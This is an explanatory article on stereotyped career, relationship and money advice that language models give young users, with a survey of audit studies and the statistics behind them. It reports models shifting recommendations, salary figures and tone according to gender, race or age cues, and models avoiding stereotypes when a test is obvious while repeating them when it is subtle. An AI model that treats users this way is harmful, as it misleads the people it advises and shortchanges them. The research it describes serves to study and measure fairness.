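# Stereotyped and biased advice from language models on careers, relationships and money, and its effect on young users

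## What biased advice is and how it differs from advice that fits the person

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these chatbots what to study, whether to leave a partner and where to put their savings. Young users, meaning teenagers and adults up to about 25, are often making such decisions for the first time and have little experience to check an answer against. Advice is biased when it changes with the group a person seems to belong to and nothing in that person's situation calls for the change.

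Suppose two 17-year-olds ask a chatbot which career to choose. Both have top marks in mathematics and biology and like building things and working with people. Their messages are identical except that one says "I'm a boy" and the other "I'm a girl". The chatbot puts biomedical engineering first for the boy and nursing first for the girl. Both answers are reasonable, and plenty of people with those marks would enjoy nursing. The problem is that the only difference between their messages has no bearing on what either teenager is good at or likes.

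### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. In the first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next word in passages that people wrote, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the real next word slightly more likely. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and also what writers tend to put near the words "woman" and "man". Carmo, in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (2026), quotes Jayathma Wickramanayake of UN Women, who traces gender bias in AI to decades of text that placed women in the home and men in business.

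In post-training, which comes later, the model learns from examples and ratings how it should answer people. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual order. The model first imitates sample answers, and then reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. Post-training turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. It can also weaken stereotypes, although the people who write and rate the answers may introduce their own biases.

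A language model gives every possible next word a probability, the software picks one partly at random, and the cycle repeats with that word added. A teenager who sends the same question twice can therefore read about engineering the first time and physiotherapy the second. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stereotype or Personalization* that the choice of words depends on everything in the message, including wording the user chose without thinking. The word "girl" changes the probability of each possible answer but usually doesn't determine which one the user gets.

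The word "girl" is an identity cue, which means anything in a conversation that signals the user's group. Names, pronouns and dialects can also be identity cues. So can facts from memory, the chatbot feature that stores facts about a user and uses them in later conversations. For example, a chatbot may draw on a name that a teenager mentioned once, months ago, while asking for help with a letter.

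A disparity is a measured difference between the advice given to two groups whose stated circumstances are the same. It can have any cause and can favour either group. Advice is stereotyped only when the disparity follows a common belief about a group rather than anything the users have said about themselves, as when a model steers girls to nursing and equally qualified boys to engineering.

### Three forms of bias

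Bias is plainest when a model recommends different things to women and men, such as nursing to a woman and engineering to a man. Eloundou and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chatbot advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The difference can be even simpler in advice about money, where the recommendation can be a single figure. Researchers have found that models suggest different salary demands to women and men.

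Bias can also appear in the emphasis or tone of advice, even when the recommendation is the same. Suppose both teenagers read that engineering would suit them. His answer focuses on pay, patents and starting a company. Hers focuses on the workload and how few women will be in her lectures, and it explains the entry requirements in simpler words. Every sentence in both answers may be true, but she still comes away with a worse impression of the same career.

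Advice can also be biased by what it leaves out. His answer mentions a paid engineering apprenticeship with a January application deadline, and hers does not. Nothing in her answer is wrong or even slanted, so she could not tell from reading it that it was biased.

A user who sees only one answer cannot detect any of this, since all three forms exist only by comparison with an answer that somebody else received. One might hope that two friends could simply put their phones side by side. The random draw makes that much less useful than it sounds. Imagine a model that puts engineering first for 60 of every 100 boys and for 40 of every 100 girls with the same profile. That is a large disparity. A girl who reads "nursing" has no reason for suspicion, because 40 of the 100 boys did not get engineering either. If she compares answers with one boy, the chance that exactly one of them got engineering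 is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If an even-handed model puts engineering first for half of each group, the chance of a mismatch is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The two friends would therefore see a mismatch about half the time with either model. Telling the models apart with reasonable confidence takes something like a hundred answers for each gender, and differences in tone can take far more. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of simpler language for some groups, a pattern they could expect to find only across several thousand chats.

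*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) notes that models do not make clear to users whether they have inferred a user's group or used that inference in the answer.

### Advice is not a decision

Much of what people know about discrimination by computers concerns decisions about people. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* describes the best-known case, a tool for screening job applicants that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's tennis" and that Amazon scrapped. The tool rated applicants, but its output went to someone else. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness in such cases third-person fairness. They distinguish it from first-person fairness, which is fairness towards the user. A person is more likely to use a chatbot to write their own résumé than to screen other people's.

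The most obvious difference is that a user can ignore advice, while a rejected applicant cannot overrule the employer. The girl can still close the chat and apply for engineering. OpenAI includes this freedom in its rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), where a sample reply to a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend begins by telling her that only she can decide. The October 2026 revision keeps the idea. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

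That freedom protects people better against a bad recommendation than against the other two forms of bias. The girl can reject nursing, but she can't consider an apprenticeship she has never heard of. The 2025 rules list selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints among the ways a model might steer a user. However, the rule forbids steering in pursuit of an agenda, and a stereotype can have the same effect on the reader without one.

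Advice also tends to lack a correct answer. OpenAI illustrates fairness with two students, Mike and Maria, who hand in the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem. If Mike gets 5 and Maria gets 4.5, at least one mark is wrong, and anyone who can read the proof can say what mark it deserves. The question "which career should I choose?" has no such answer key. Even after ten years, a contented nurse cannot know how she would have fared as an engineer. Standard fairness tests have the same difficulty. Statistical parity compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision, but a page of career suggestions contains no yes or no to count. Bias is easier to prove in advice that does have a right answer, such as how much interest a loan will cost.

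Finally, no institution records what happens after a chatbot gives advice. An employer that screens applicants has a list of who applied and whom it hired, which a court or regulator can ask for. The company behind a chatbot may well store the conversation, but nobody writes down that a 17-year-old dropped physics the following week. A school counsellor with old-fashioned ideas has colleagues who may notice, and can only reach one school. Eloundou and colleagues point out that when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, a bias too slight for any one user to see could still reinforce stereotypes in aggregate.

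### Tailoring and stereotyping

Good advice differs from person to person, so a difference between two answers does not by itself prove bias. Tailoring means fitting advice to facts or preferences that the user has stated. If the girl adds that she faints at the sight of blood, nursing should drop down her list. If the boy adds that he needs to earn money within two years, a long degree should drop down his. A simple way to tell tailoring from stereotyping is to swap these details between them. If he is now the one who faints and she is the one who needs the money, tailored advice should move nursing down his list and a long degree down hers, while stereotyped advice will still depend on gender.

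*Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, which counts a job suggestion as biased whenever the occupation corresponds to some aspect of the person's identity. Its examples include suggesting farm labour to a Latino man and translation for Spanish speakers to a Latino trans man. Both suggestions count as biased because the request contained only the person's identity, and in the second case the model assumed that the man spoke Spanish. The definition would go too far in a real conversation where he had said that he spoke Spanish and liked languages, because suggesting translation would then be ordinary tailoring.

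It can be hard to tell what users mean when they mention a group. Kantharuban and colleagues read a phrase such as "keep in mind, I am Black" as a sign that the user wants the advice to take race into account. They do not read it that way when a high-school student asking about universities mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) treats adaptation as personalization when the user explicitly asks for it, and as stereotyping when it is neither requested nor relevant. On that view, a user who writes "I'm a girl" in a career question is not asking the model to guess her preferences. People mention their gender for many reasons, often just to introduce themselves. It is probably reasonable for the model to bring up things that depend on gender, such as a scholarship open only to women, but not things that girls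 supposedly prefer. The scholarship adds to her options, whereas suggesting nursing instead of engineering disregards interests she has just described.

There is a serious argument for personalizing advice by demographics. If most girls with this profile did prefer nursing, guessing nursing would please more of them than guessing engineering, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a case for demographic personalization can rest on expected benefit to the user. The argument is strongest when the model has no other information. Here it has the girl's marks and interests, which are far better evidence about her than an average is, and its reply can include a question when that information isn't enough. Averages also reflect the advice and rules under which earlier generations of girls chose. A wrong guess harms the girl who is unlike the average, and she will not learn that there was a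 guess. *Reading Between the Prompts* takes the middle position that inferring who the user is can help but should not rest on stereotypes alone.

OpenAI's current rules make a related distinction, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article on the October 2026 revision. Under the rules, models should separate what a user has said from what the model has concluded, and should not use stored context merely because it is available. The article also notes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the rules.

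### When the group matters

A model can give bad advice by ignoring relevant differences between groups as well as by applying irrelevant ones. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on fairness treats every difference between groups as a fault, and so confuses fair differentiation with harmful prejudice. The US draft applies only to men, for example, so an 18-year-old who asks about it needs an answer that depends on gender. Group membership is relevant to advice mainly when it affects a legal right or duty, or a risk the user asks about.

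A young Muslim woman applying to an American clothing shop that bans headwear might ask whether the shop can reject her for wearing a hijab. Her religion is central to the answer because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, a protection that does not cover an applicant in a baseball cap. If the woman then asks how to prepare for the interview, or whether to aim for a management post, her religion is irrelevant.

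A 20-year-old man may ask whether he and his boyfriend can safely share a hotel room in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships. An answer that ignored his sexuality would be dangerous. The same man might ask what to do about a boyfriend who keeps cancelling plans. A woman with the same complaint about her boyfriend should get the same range of options, and the model should not advise one of them to talk it over and the other to leave.

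The right advice about money often depends on age. A 17-year-old American who wants to buy shares generally needs an account that an adult manages, and OpenAI names age restrictions as a case in which a model may treat people differently. But a man and a woman who are both 22 and have the same income, savings, plans and stated tolerance for losses should get the same advice about how much to invest. Women live longer on average, which can matter when working out how long a pension must last, though that is no reason to point a young woman towards a savings account and a young man towards the stock market.

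## How a model picks up who is asking and answers with a stereotype

A chatbot calculates its reply from every word of the conversation, so a cue about the user's identity can change the advice just as an exam mark can. The cue may be as plain as "I'm a girl" or as slight as a pronoun in a teacher's reference that the user has pasted in. The chatbot can therefore give stereotyped advice without working out who the user is as a separate step.

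### From cue to answer

When the 17-year-old girl with top marks in mathematics and biology sends her message, the software splits it into short pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which blends in information from earlier text. By the end, the numbers that determine the next word reflect "girl" as well as "biology". If "girl" appeared near "nurse" more often than near "engineer" in the training text, the model may give "nursing" a somewhat higher probability than it would for a boy.

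This can happen even when she expresses no preference. The effect is probably strongest then, because "which career should I choose?" has dozens of acceptable answers and her message gives the model little basis for choosing between them. The model still has to produce an answer, and group associations help determine which one.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, traced how five fairly small models pick up who is asking and answer with a stereotype. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations on the same topics. In one version the user hinted at a race, gender or age group, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or asking about playground games. In the other the user mentioned neutral details instead. Both versions ended with the same request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child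 significantly changed the films in all five models. Hints that the user was white did not do so in any of them, possibly because the default answer already resembles the one a white user would get.

The researchers also compared the models' internal numbers for the two versions. Where the recommended films shifted strongly, a larger internal difference generally went with a larger shift, with correlations of up to 0.87. Then, while the model was writing, they removed the part of the internal numbers that corresponded to one kind of hint. In one model, Qwen3-8B, this weakened the effect of race, gender and age hints more than an instruction to ignore the user's demographics did. This is good evidence that the internal difference helps cause the shift. It doesn't show that the model inferred the user was a child, since a conversation about playground games may lead to children's films simply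 because of its subject.

*Reading Between the Prompts* gives more direct evidence that models infer who the user is. The researchers generated 14,000 conversations in which users asked about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, and trained a simple classifier to predict the user's group from a model's internal numbers. After stereotypically Asian topics, the classifier labelled the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Even when users had stated their gender, if they then talked about things stereotypical of another, the classifier picked the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Yet when users who had not stated their gender or race asked the models what it was, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so asking a chatbot what it has assumed is a poor check.

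### Where the associations come from

The text that models learn from can misdescribe the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, Nature, 2025) tested this with age, because official records show how old workers are. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women appeared younger than men, and the gap was widest for well-paid, high-status jobs. Nine language models trained on internet text contained the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a role was linked to men, the more strongly it tended to be linked to old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 social categories.

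The researchers then looked for the association in résumés, which users might well request. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each request gave an occupation and one of 32 names, half of them female. The female and male names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. ChatGPT also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each year of age added only about 0.04 points more for men than for women. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

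Those requests contained nothing about the applicant's history, so ChatGPT had to make one up. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault explains that a résumé draws on many ideas about what a job requires and who makes a good candidate, which leaves "countless opportunities for stereotypes to slip in". A 19-year-old who supplies her own dates and jobs for a résumé removes most of those opportunities, but many remain when she asks which career would suit her.

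The same distortion can affect people directly. In another part of the study, 459 people in the US searched for images on Google. One group looked up occupations and uploaded a picture of someone in each, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Both groups estimated the average age of people in the occupations. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. Part of that gap may reflect what participants already believed, since they chose their own pictures. In the control group, people who thought of an occupation as mostly female guessed 2.15 years lower, and this gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that had searched for occupations. The experiment tested image search, so it is only indirect evidence of how chatbot advice affects readers.

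### Cues in the way people write

Users who give no name or gender still leave cues about who they are in their vocabulary and phrasing. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) looked for the effects of these cues in 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people talked to 21 language models and reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They added one new question to each conversation, worded the same for everyone, and recorded how Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered it.

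The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, with 100 to 132 questions in each area. Each question called for yes, no or a single number, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. In one salary question, the user had a computer science degree, three years of freelance work and an offer from a large technology company in Seattle. The user asked what starting salary to request.

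The study reports two measures, sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the share of questions in an area on which a model answered one group significantly differently from a reference group, such as women from men. Bias is a difference in the same direction across the whole area. For example, a model that told women more often than men to see a doctor for headaches, but less often for fevers, would be sensitive to gender but might show no bias.

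Both models were sensitive to gender and ethnicity in all five areas. In some areas they answered women differently from men, or Black users differently from white users, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce a significant difference on about 5%. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain. The biases were less uniform, and several were unexpected.

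| Area | Consistent differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Starting salaries | Both models suggested less to non-white users than to white users. Llama 3 suggested more to women than to men, and Qwen3 more to non-binary users than to men. |
| Medical advice | Both models tended to send non-white users to a doctor more often than white users, except users of mixed ethnicity, whom they sent less often. Qwen3 sent non-binary users less often than men. |
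| Legal rights | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users, and users of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. |
| Government benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified than to tell men so. |
| Politically charged facts | Both models gave more liberal answers to women and non-binary users than to men. Compared with white users, Hispanic users got more liberal answers and Black users more conservative ones. |

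The average salary differences were small, at most a little over $400, which is less than half a percent of a $100,000 salary. Llama 3's higher figures for women run against the traditional stereotype and may be an overcorrection caused by attempts to remove bias, but the study did not test for a cause. The results for Black users are also hard to interpret because nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the comparison cannot separate ethnicity from region.

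Kearney and colleagues' title attributes these effects to the way people talk, but the study did not separate that from the topic of the chat or from direct statements of gender or age, which some users may have made. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that models often gave groups significantly different answers in high-stakes situations, but that the differences were small and came mainly from what people had talked about. The models were poor at inferring who the users were. A young woman could still get worse advice because of a topic that women raise more often, even if the model had no internal representation of her gender.

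Wording alone can also change a model's answer. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles based on linguistic studies of gender. One style used features more common in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was direct and used "I". GPT-4, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models all tended to answer the women's style with plainer text. GPT-4's replies to that style were also slightly less formal, with emails averaging 60.2 on a formality index, against 63.1 for the direct style. Its replies to the two styles did not differ significantly in politeness or in a measure of confidence.

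Imitation explains only part of this, since the complexity of a request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's replies. An instruction to sign off with a typically female or male name had almost no effect, so it is doubtful that the models were reacting to gender itself. They may have reacted to hedging, in which case a hesitant boy would get the same plainer letter, and women would get it more often on average. Field makes a similar point in Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), a trade article from October, saying that anyone who writes with hedges or expressive adjectives could get less sophisticated text. Names may matter more when the model has to invent facts about a person, as in the résumé experiment.

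It is less clear that the plainer letters would harm anyone. In the paper, an AI judge rated the texts as tied on competence in 67 of 103 usable comparisons, and preferred those from the men's style in 25 and those from the women's style in 11. The article, however, quotes Van Koevering as saying that the judge chose texts from the men's style "most of the time" when asked which seemed more authoritative and competent. The rewritten requests were also somewhat artificial. Readers rated those in the women's style 3.35 out of 5 for realism, against 4.33 for the direct ones.

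### What post-training removes and what it leaves

Post-training depends on ratings of answers, and raters can easily mark down an openly prejudiced statement such as "women are bad at engineering". A recommendation of nursing looks harmless on its own, so a rater who judges one answer at a time can't notice the bias any more easily than the user can. Training can therefore stop a model from stating prejudices openly without changing its biased recommendations.

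*Aligned but Blind* (2025) measured a similar split in Llama 3 70B by comparing versions of the model with and without post-training. On an explicit test of racial bias, the rate of biased answers was 49.6% without post-training and 8.13% with it. The researchers also used a word-association task in which an unbiased model would attach "black" and "white" to negative words equally often. On this task, bias was higher with post-training, at 91.4% compared with 64.1% without it. The researchers think the post-trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours and so didn't apply its caution about race. When they used names typical of racial groups instead, the rate was only 38.5%. Similarly, a model may not apply its caution about gender to a question about careers, because it doesn't look like a question about gender.

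Newer models also refuse to complete negative stereotypes more often than positive ones. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When given fill-in-the-blank sentences about Indian castes, the models refused 8.7% of the time if the description was negative, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of the time if it was positive, such as "pure". When they did answer, they almost always chose the caste that the stereotype predicts. This matters for advice because career suggestions are usually positive, so a model that refuses to say girls are bad at engineering may still tell boys more often than girls that they would be good at it.

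When GPT-5.4-mini agreed to choose which of two groups should get authority or resources, it picked the stereotyped option every time, compared with 57% of the time in the subtler task of completing sentences. These results give weaker support to the study's broader claim that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious and repeat them when it is not.

Post-training may also shift a model's answers as a whole while leaving the stereotyped order of occupations in place. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. GPT-2 XL, which predates modern post-training, made 82% of its characters men. But in all ten newer models, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male matched people's stereotypes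 more closely than it matched employment figures. The comparison with GPT-2 XL is only suggestive, because the newer models differ from it in many ways besides post-training.

### Memory and long conversations

Cues can accumulate over a long conversation, but when Yan and colleagues combined two kinds, such as race and age, film recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. Software with memory can also add facts from earlier conversations to the model's input, so a note that the user is a single mother with two jobs can influence a reply on an unrelated topic.

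*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on what a person in a short scenario most likely feels. In one scenario, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The researchers dropped questions whose answers might reasonably depend on someone's background and asked the rest with and without an invented user profile in memory. The profiles significantly changed results in 11 models, mostly for the worse, even though the questions were about the person in the scenario and not the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% correct to 80.1% with a privileged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's. Most of that loss came from having any profile at all, since the difference between the two kinds of user was only 2.7 percentage points.

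The researchers also had three models choose advice for users who described their own anger, sadness or fear. The models' performance still differed by users' age and gender, but not always in the same direction. Claude 3.7 did worse for women and non-binary users than for men, while a small Qwen3 model did better for them.

The information a chatbot stores about a user can be wrong as well as irrelevant. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes mistake hypothetical examples, or messages written by other people, for information about the user. A teenager who pastes in a friend's message about debt could be recorded as having money problems herself. The mistake may then persist. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested a running memory record that included a field for demographics, and told the models to keep old entries unless the user contradicted them, as deployed memory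 systems tend to do.

Personalization also seems to affect what users do. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from language models every day for five days. Some models drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user, and others had neither. People with personalized models sought advice and shared information differently from the rest, so memory may influence which cues users supply later.

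### Whether a stated age changes the advice

Models largely retain an age that a user states. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, users could open with an introduction such as "I am a 16-year-old". After six rounds of neutral conversation, all three models still gave the correct age group the highest probability about 90% of the time. When age was relevant to a question, however, Gemma mentioned the correct age group in about 38% of its answers and no age group in about 56%, though an answer can suit a 16-year-old without mentioning the user's age.

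The evidence is clearer that age can affect answers when users only hint at it, since models suggested different films to users who seemed to be children. Some of that difference may be desirable, and Yan and colleagues warn that removing it could remove protection as well as stereotypes. Kearney and colleagues found that, among the adults in PRISM, models gave older users lower salary figures than younger users with the same qualifications and were less likely to advise them to see a doctor. None of these experiments compared the career, relationship or money advice that a 16-year-old and a 22-year-old would get in the same circumstances.

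## How biased advice is measured

Researchers look for patterns across hundreds of answers, because a single answer cannot reveal a bias. Their main method is the paired-prompt audit, in which they send a model the same request many times, change only the identity cue and compare the answers. Eloundou and colleagues place the method in a long tradition of experiments with names. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Those under names such as Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those under names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

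Researchers can detect small differences in how a model treats people by changing only the cue to a person's identity, such as a name. Knowledge at Wharton, a US business school's online magazine, describes a study of hiring by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues. A standard measure, which compares the success rates of different groups of applicants, gave results too imprecise for strong conclusions. The researchers then gave 11 models the same résumés and interview transcripts, varying only the names and pronouns. Women and members of racial minorities scored slightly higher than white men, often by just a few percentage points.

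### The steps of an audit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot advises young women to ask for less pay than young men. She first writes requests that a real user might send, such as "I've just finished a computer science degree and a company in Denver has offered me a job. What salary should I ask for?" The answer may depend on the city or the phrasing, so she writes several dozen versions.

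The researcher then chooses the identity cue. She might add "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man", sign the message with a name, or use a persona, which is an invented user profile. She keeps everything else fixed, including the degree, the model version, any hidden instructions that precede the user's message, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Each request starts a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. She should ideally also include a version with no cue, to show whether the model lowers its figure for women or raises it for men.

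Because a model's answers vary at random, researchers send every version of a question many times. They must then convert the text into something they can count. For pay, they can extract the figure, with a rule fixed in advance for answers that give a range. For career advice, they might record which occupation comes first, and for a relationship question, whether the answer recommends leaving. The person coding the answers shouldn't know which group received them, since that knowledge can influence the coding.

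### How large is the difference?

Suppose the researcher collects 200 answers for men, which average $101,000, and 200 for women, which average $98,000. The difference in means is one average minus the other, here $3,000. Cohen's d divides that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average. If the standard deviation is $6,000 in both groups,

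d = $3,000 / $6,000 = 0.5.

Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.5, the two sets of answers overlap a great deal. If the answers follow a bell curve, and a man and a woman each drew one at random from their own set, his figure would be higher about 64% of the time.

These labels can mislead in an audit. They come from psychology, where the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. In an audit, it largely reflects the model's own randomness, which the researcher can adjust. If a lower temperature cut the standard deviation to $1,500 without changing the averages, d would rise to 2, but the women's average would still be $3,000 lower. For advice about money, the gap in dollars is usually easier to interpret.

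A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference, meaning the one she would find with unlimited answers. If she repeated the whole audit many times, about 95% of her 95% intervals would contain it. She first calculates the standard error, which measures how much the difference in means would vary from one audit to the next:

standard error = $6,000 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = $600

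95% interval = $3,000 ± 1.96 × $600, or about $1,820 to $4,180.

Zero lies well outside this interval, so the $3,000 gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 answers per group, the interval would run from about −$700 to $6,700. That range includes zero, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Yes-or-no outcomes call for a different measure, the odds ratio. Suppose new parents ask how to return to work, and the model suggests childcare support in 40 of 100 answers to women and 20 of 100 answers to men. The odds for each group are the number of answers with the suggestion divided by the number without it:

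odds ratio = (40/60) / (20/80) ≈ 2.7.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the 95% interval here is roughly 1.4 to 5.0. The women in this example get the suggestion only twice as often as the men, although people often misread an odds ratio of 2.7 as "2.7 times as likely". The ratio also doesn't show which group is worse off. The model may be treating childcare as a mother's job, while the fathers miss out on useful advice.

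Most audits make many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. When Eloundou and colleagues searched for differences in style, they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each would fall from 5% to 0.25%. An audit with this stricter threshold will miss some small differences that are real.

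### How the design affects the result

An explicit cue such as "I'm a girl" states the user's group clearly, but it is slightly odd in a question about salaries, and the model may interpret it as a request for advice aimed at girls. Implicit cues such as names are more natural but weaker, and they also carry other information. Audits with explicit cues are better for testing whether a model can give biased advice, while those with implicit cues come closer to showing what users ordinarily receive.

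The form of the question also affects what a study can find. If the researcher lets the model answer freely, she can study tone and omissions, but she has to interpret long texts. If she gives the model ten occupations to rank, she gets numbers that need little interpretation, but she cannot discover that the model would never have mentioned apprenticeships to girls, because her list already includes them.

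*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) shows how much results can depend on the task. It combines 14 sets of tests, with 60,469 different prompts, and measures 19 kinds of harmful behaviour related to gender. Pikuliak ran it on 12 models in March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives results from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias.

| What the model did | Range across the 12 models |
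|---|---|
| Wrote emails accepting or rejecting female and male job applicants | 0.00–0.03 |
| Said whether it agreed with a stereotype, such as "Women are emotional" | 0.02–0.08 |
| Chose whether men, women or neither would be likelier to say "I am emotional" | 0.11–0.69 |
| Judged who was right in a couple's quarrel, before and after the partners swapped genders | 0.13–0.63 |
| Invented a character for a given occupation | 0.57–0.84 |

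These models would have seemed fair to a researcher who used only the first task and heavily biased to one who used only the last. Judging the quarrel, where the models often favoured the woman, is perhaps the task closest to giving advice. But it is also artificial, because it makes the model name a winner, which a sensible adviser might decline to do. Pikuliak acknowledges that some of the tests don't resemble normal use and that most rely on a single prompt template. *GenderBench* labels each result as healthy, cautionary, critical or catastrophic, using thresholds that Pikuliak concedes are subjective.

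A recent audit of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5, made the most extensive use of forced choices. It was a sockpuppet audit, in which a program poses as a user. The researchers wrote 20 sentences about a worker doing an everyday task, inserted each of 72 occupations in turn, and had the models fill a gap with the Chinese word for "he" or "she". They then compared the share of "she" with the share of women in China's census. Both models tended to exaggerate existing imbalances. For instance, women make up 73% of accountants in the census, but Qwen chose "she" 92% of the time. Women make up 17% of makers of wood products, but both models chose "she" about 10% of the time.

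The researchers collected 2.88 million answers, but that number overstates the strength of the evidence. In the main experiment they set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so the 1,000 rounds differed mainly in the order of the sentences and options. In effect they had 20 sentences per occupation. Smaller runs at higher temperatures produced the same overall pattern. The audit is also limited as evidence about advice, because the simulated users had no gender and a model can associate engineers with men but still recommend engineering to a girl.

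### Testing a model or testing a product

Most researchers send their requests through a programming interface, which lets them automate thousands of calls and control the settings. Young people mostly use an app, where the company adds its own instructions, stored memories and safeguards, so a model that passes a researcher's test may behave differently in the app. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness depends on context, and considers the obligations of companies that provide AI systems separately from those of companies that deploy them.

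Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the user's name either through ChatGPT's memory or through custom instructions, a feature in which users describe themselves. The same tasks tended to produce stereotypes in both cases, but stereotypes were about twice as common with memory. This may be partly because ChatGPT added instructions to the custom profile describing it as irrelevant to 99% of requests. Outside researchers could reproduce custom instructions through the programming interface but could not fully reproduce memory, so their audits may have underestimated the bias that users with memory encountered.

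### Who judges the answers

Many researchers use another language model to judge whether two long answers differ in a way that matters, because human raters are slow and expensive and can't read millions of private chats. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o. At first, they told it which answer had gone to a woman, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often doing so again when they swapped the labels. They fixed much of this by hiding the labels. They then asked GPT-4o to identify which answer a stereotype would assign to a woman and which to a man, or to conclude that no stereotype applied. They also had it judge each pair in both orders.

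For gender stereotypes, the model judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average rating from crowd workers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of answers to Black and white users, only 0.34 for Hispanic and white users, and 0.48 for judging which answer used simpler language. Judges from the Claude and Llama families did not agree with people substantially better. The model judge is therefore fairly trustworthy on gender stereotypes, at least for the 50 answer pairs in that check, and much less so on ethnicity and simplicity of language. Pikuliak avoids model judges because of concerns about their reproducibility and bias, and relies on simple rules such as counting pronouns. These rules make the scoring transparent but restrict the tests to questions whose answers are easy to count.

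### Is the bias common in real conversations?

Constructed tests can show that a model is capable of bias, but not how often users encounter it. The most direct evidence on frequency is still the OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues, although the models it tested are now old. The researchers took 1.1 million English requests that subscribers had sent to ChatGPT up to January 2024 and sorted most of them into 66 tasks, including career advice. They kept only the first message of each chat. Six models then answered these requests, or public ones from other chat collections, as if the user had a typically female or male name.

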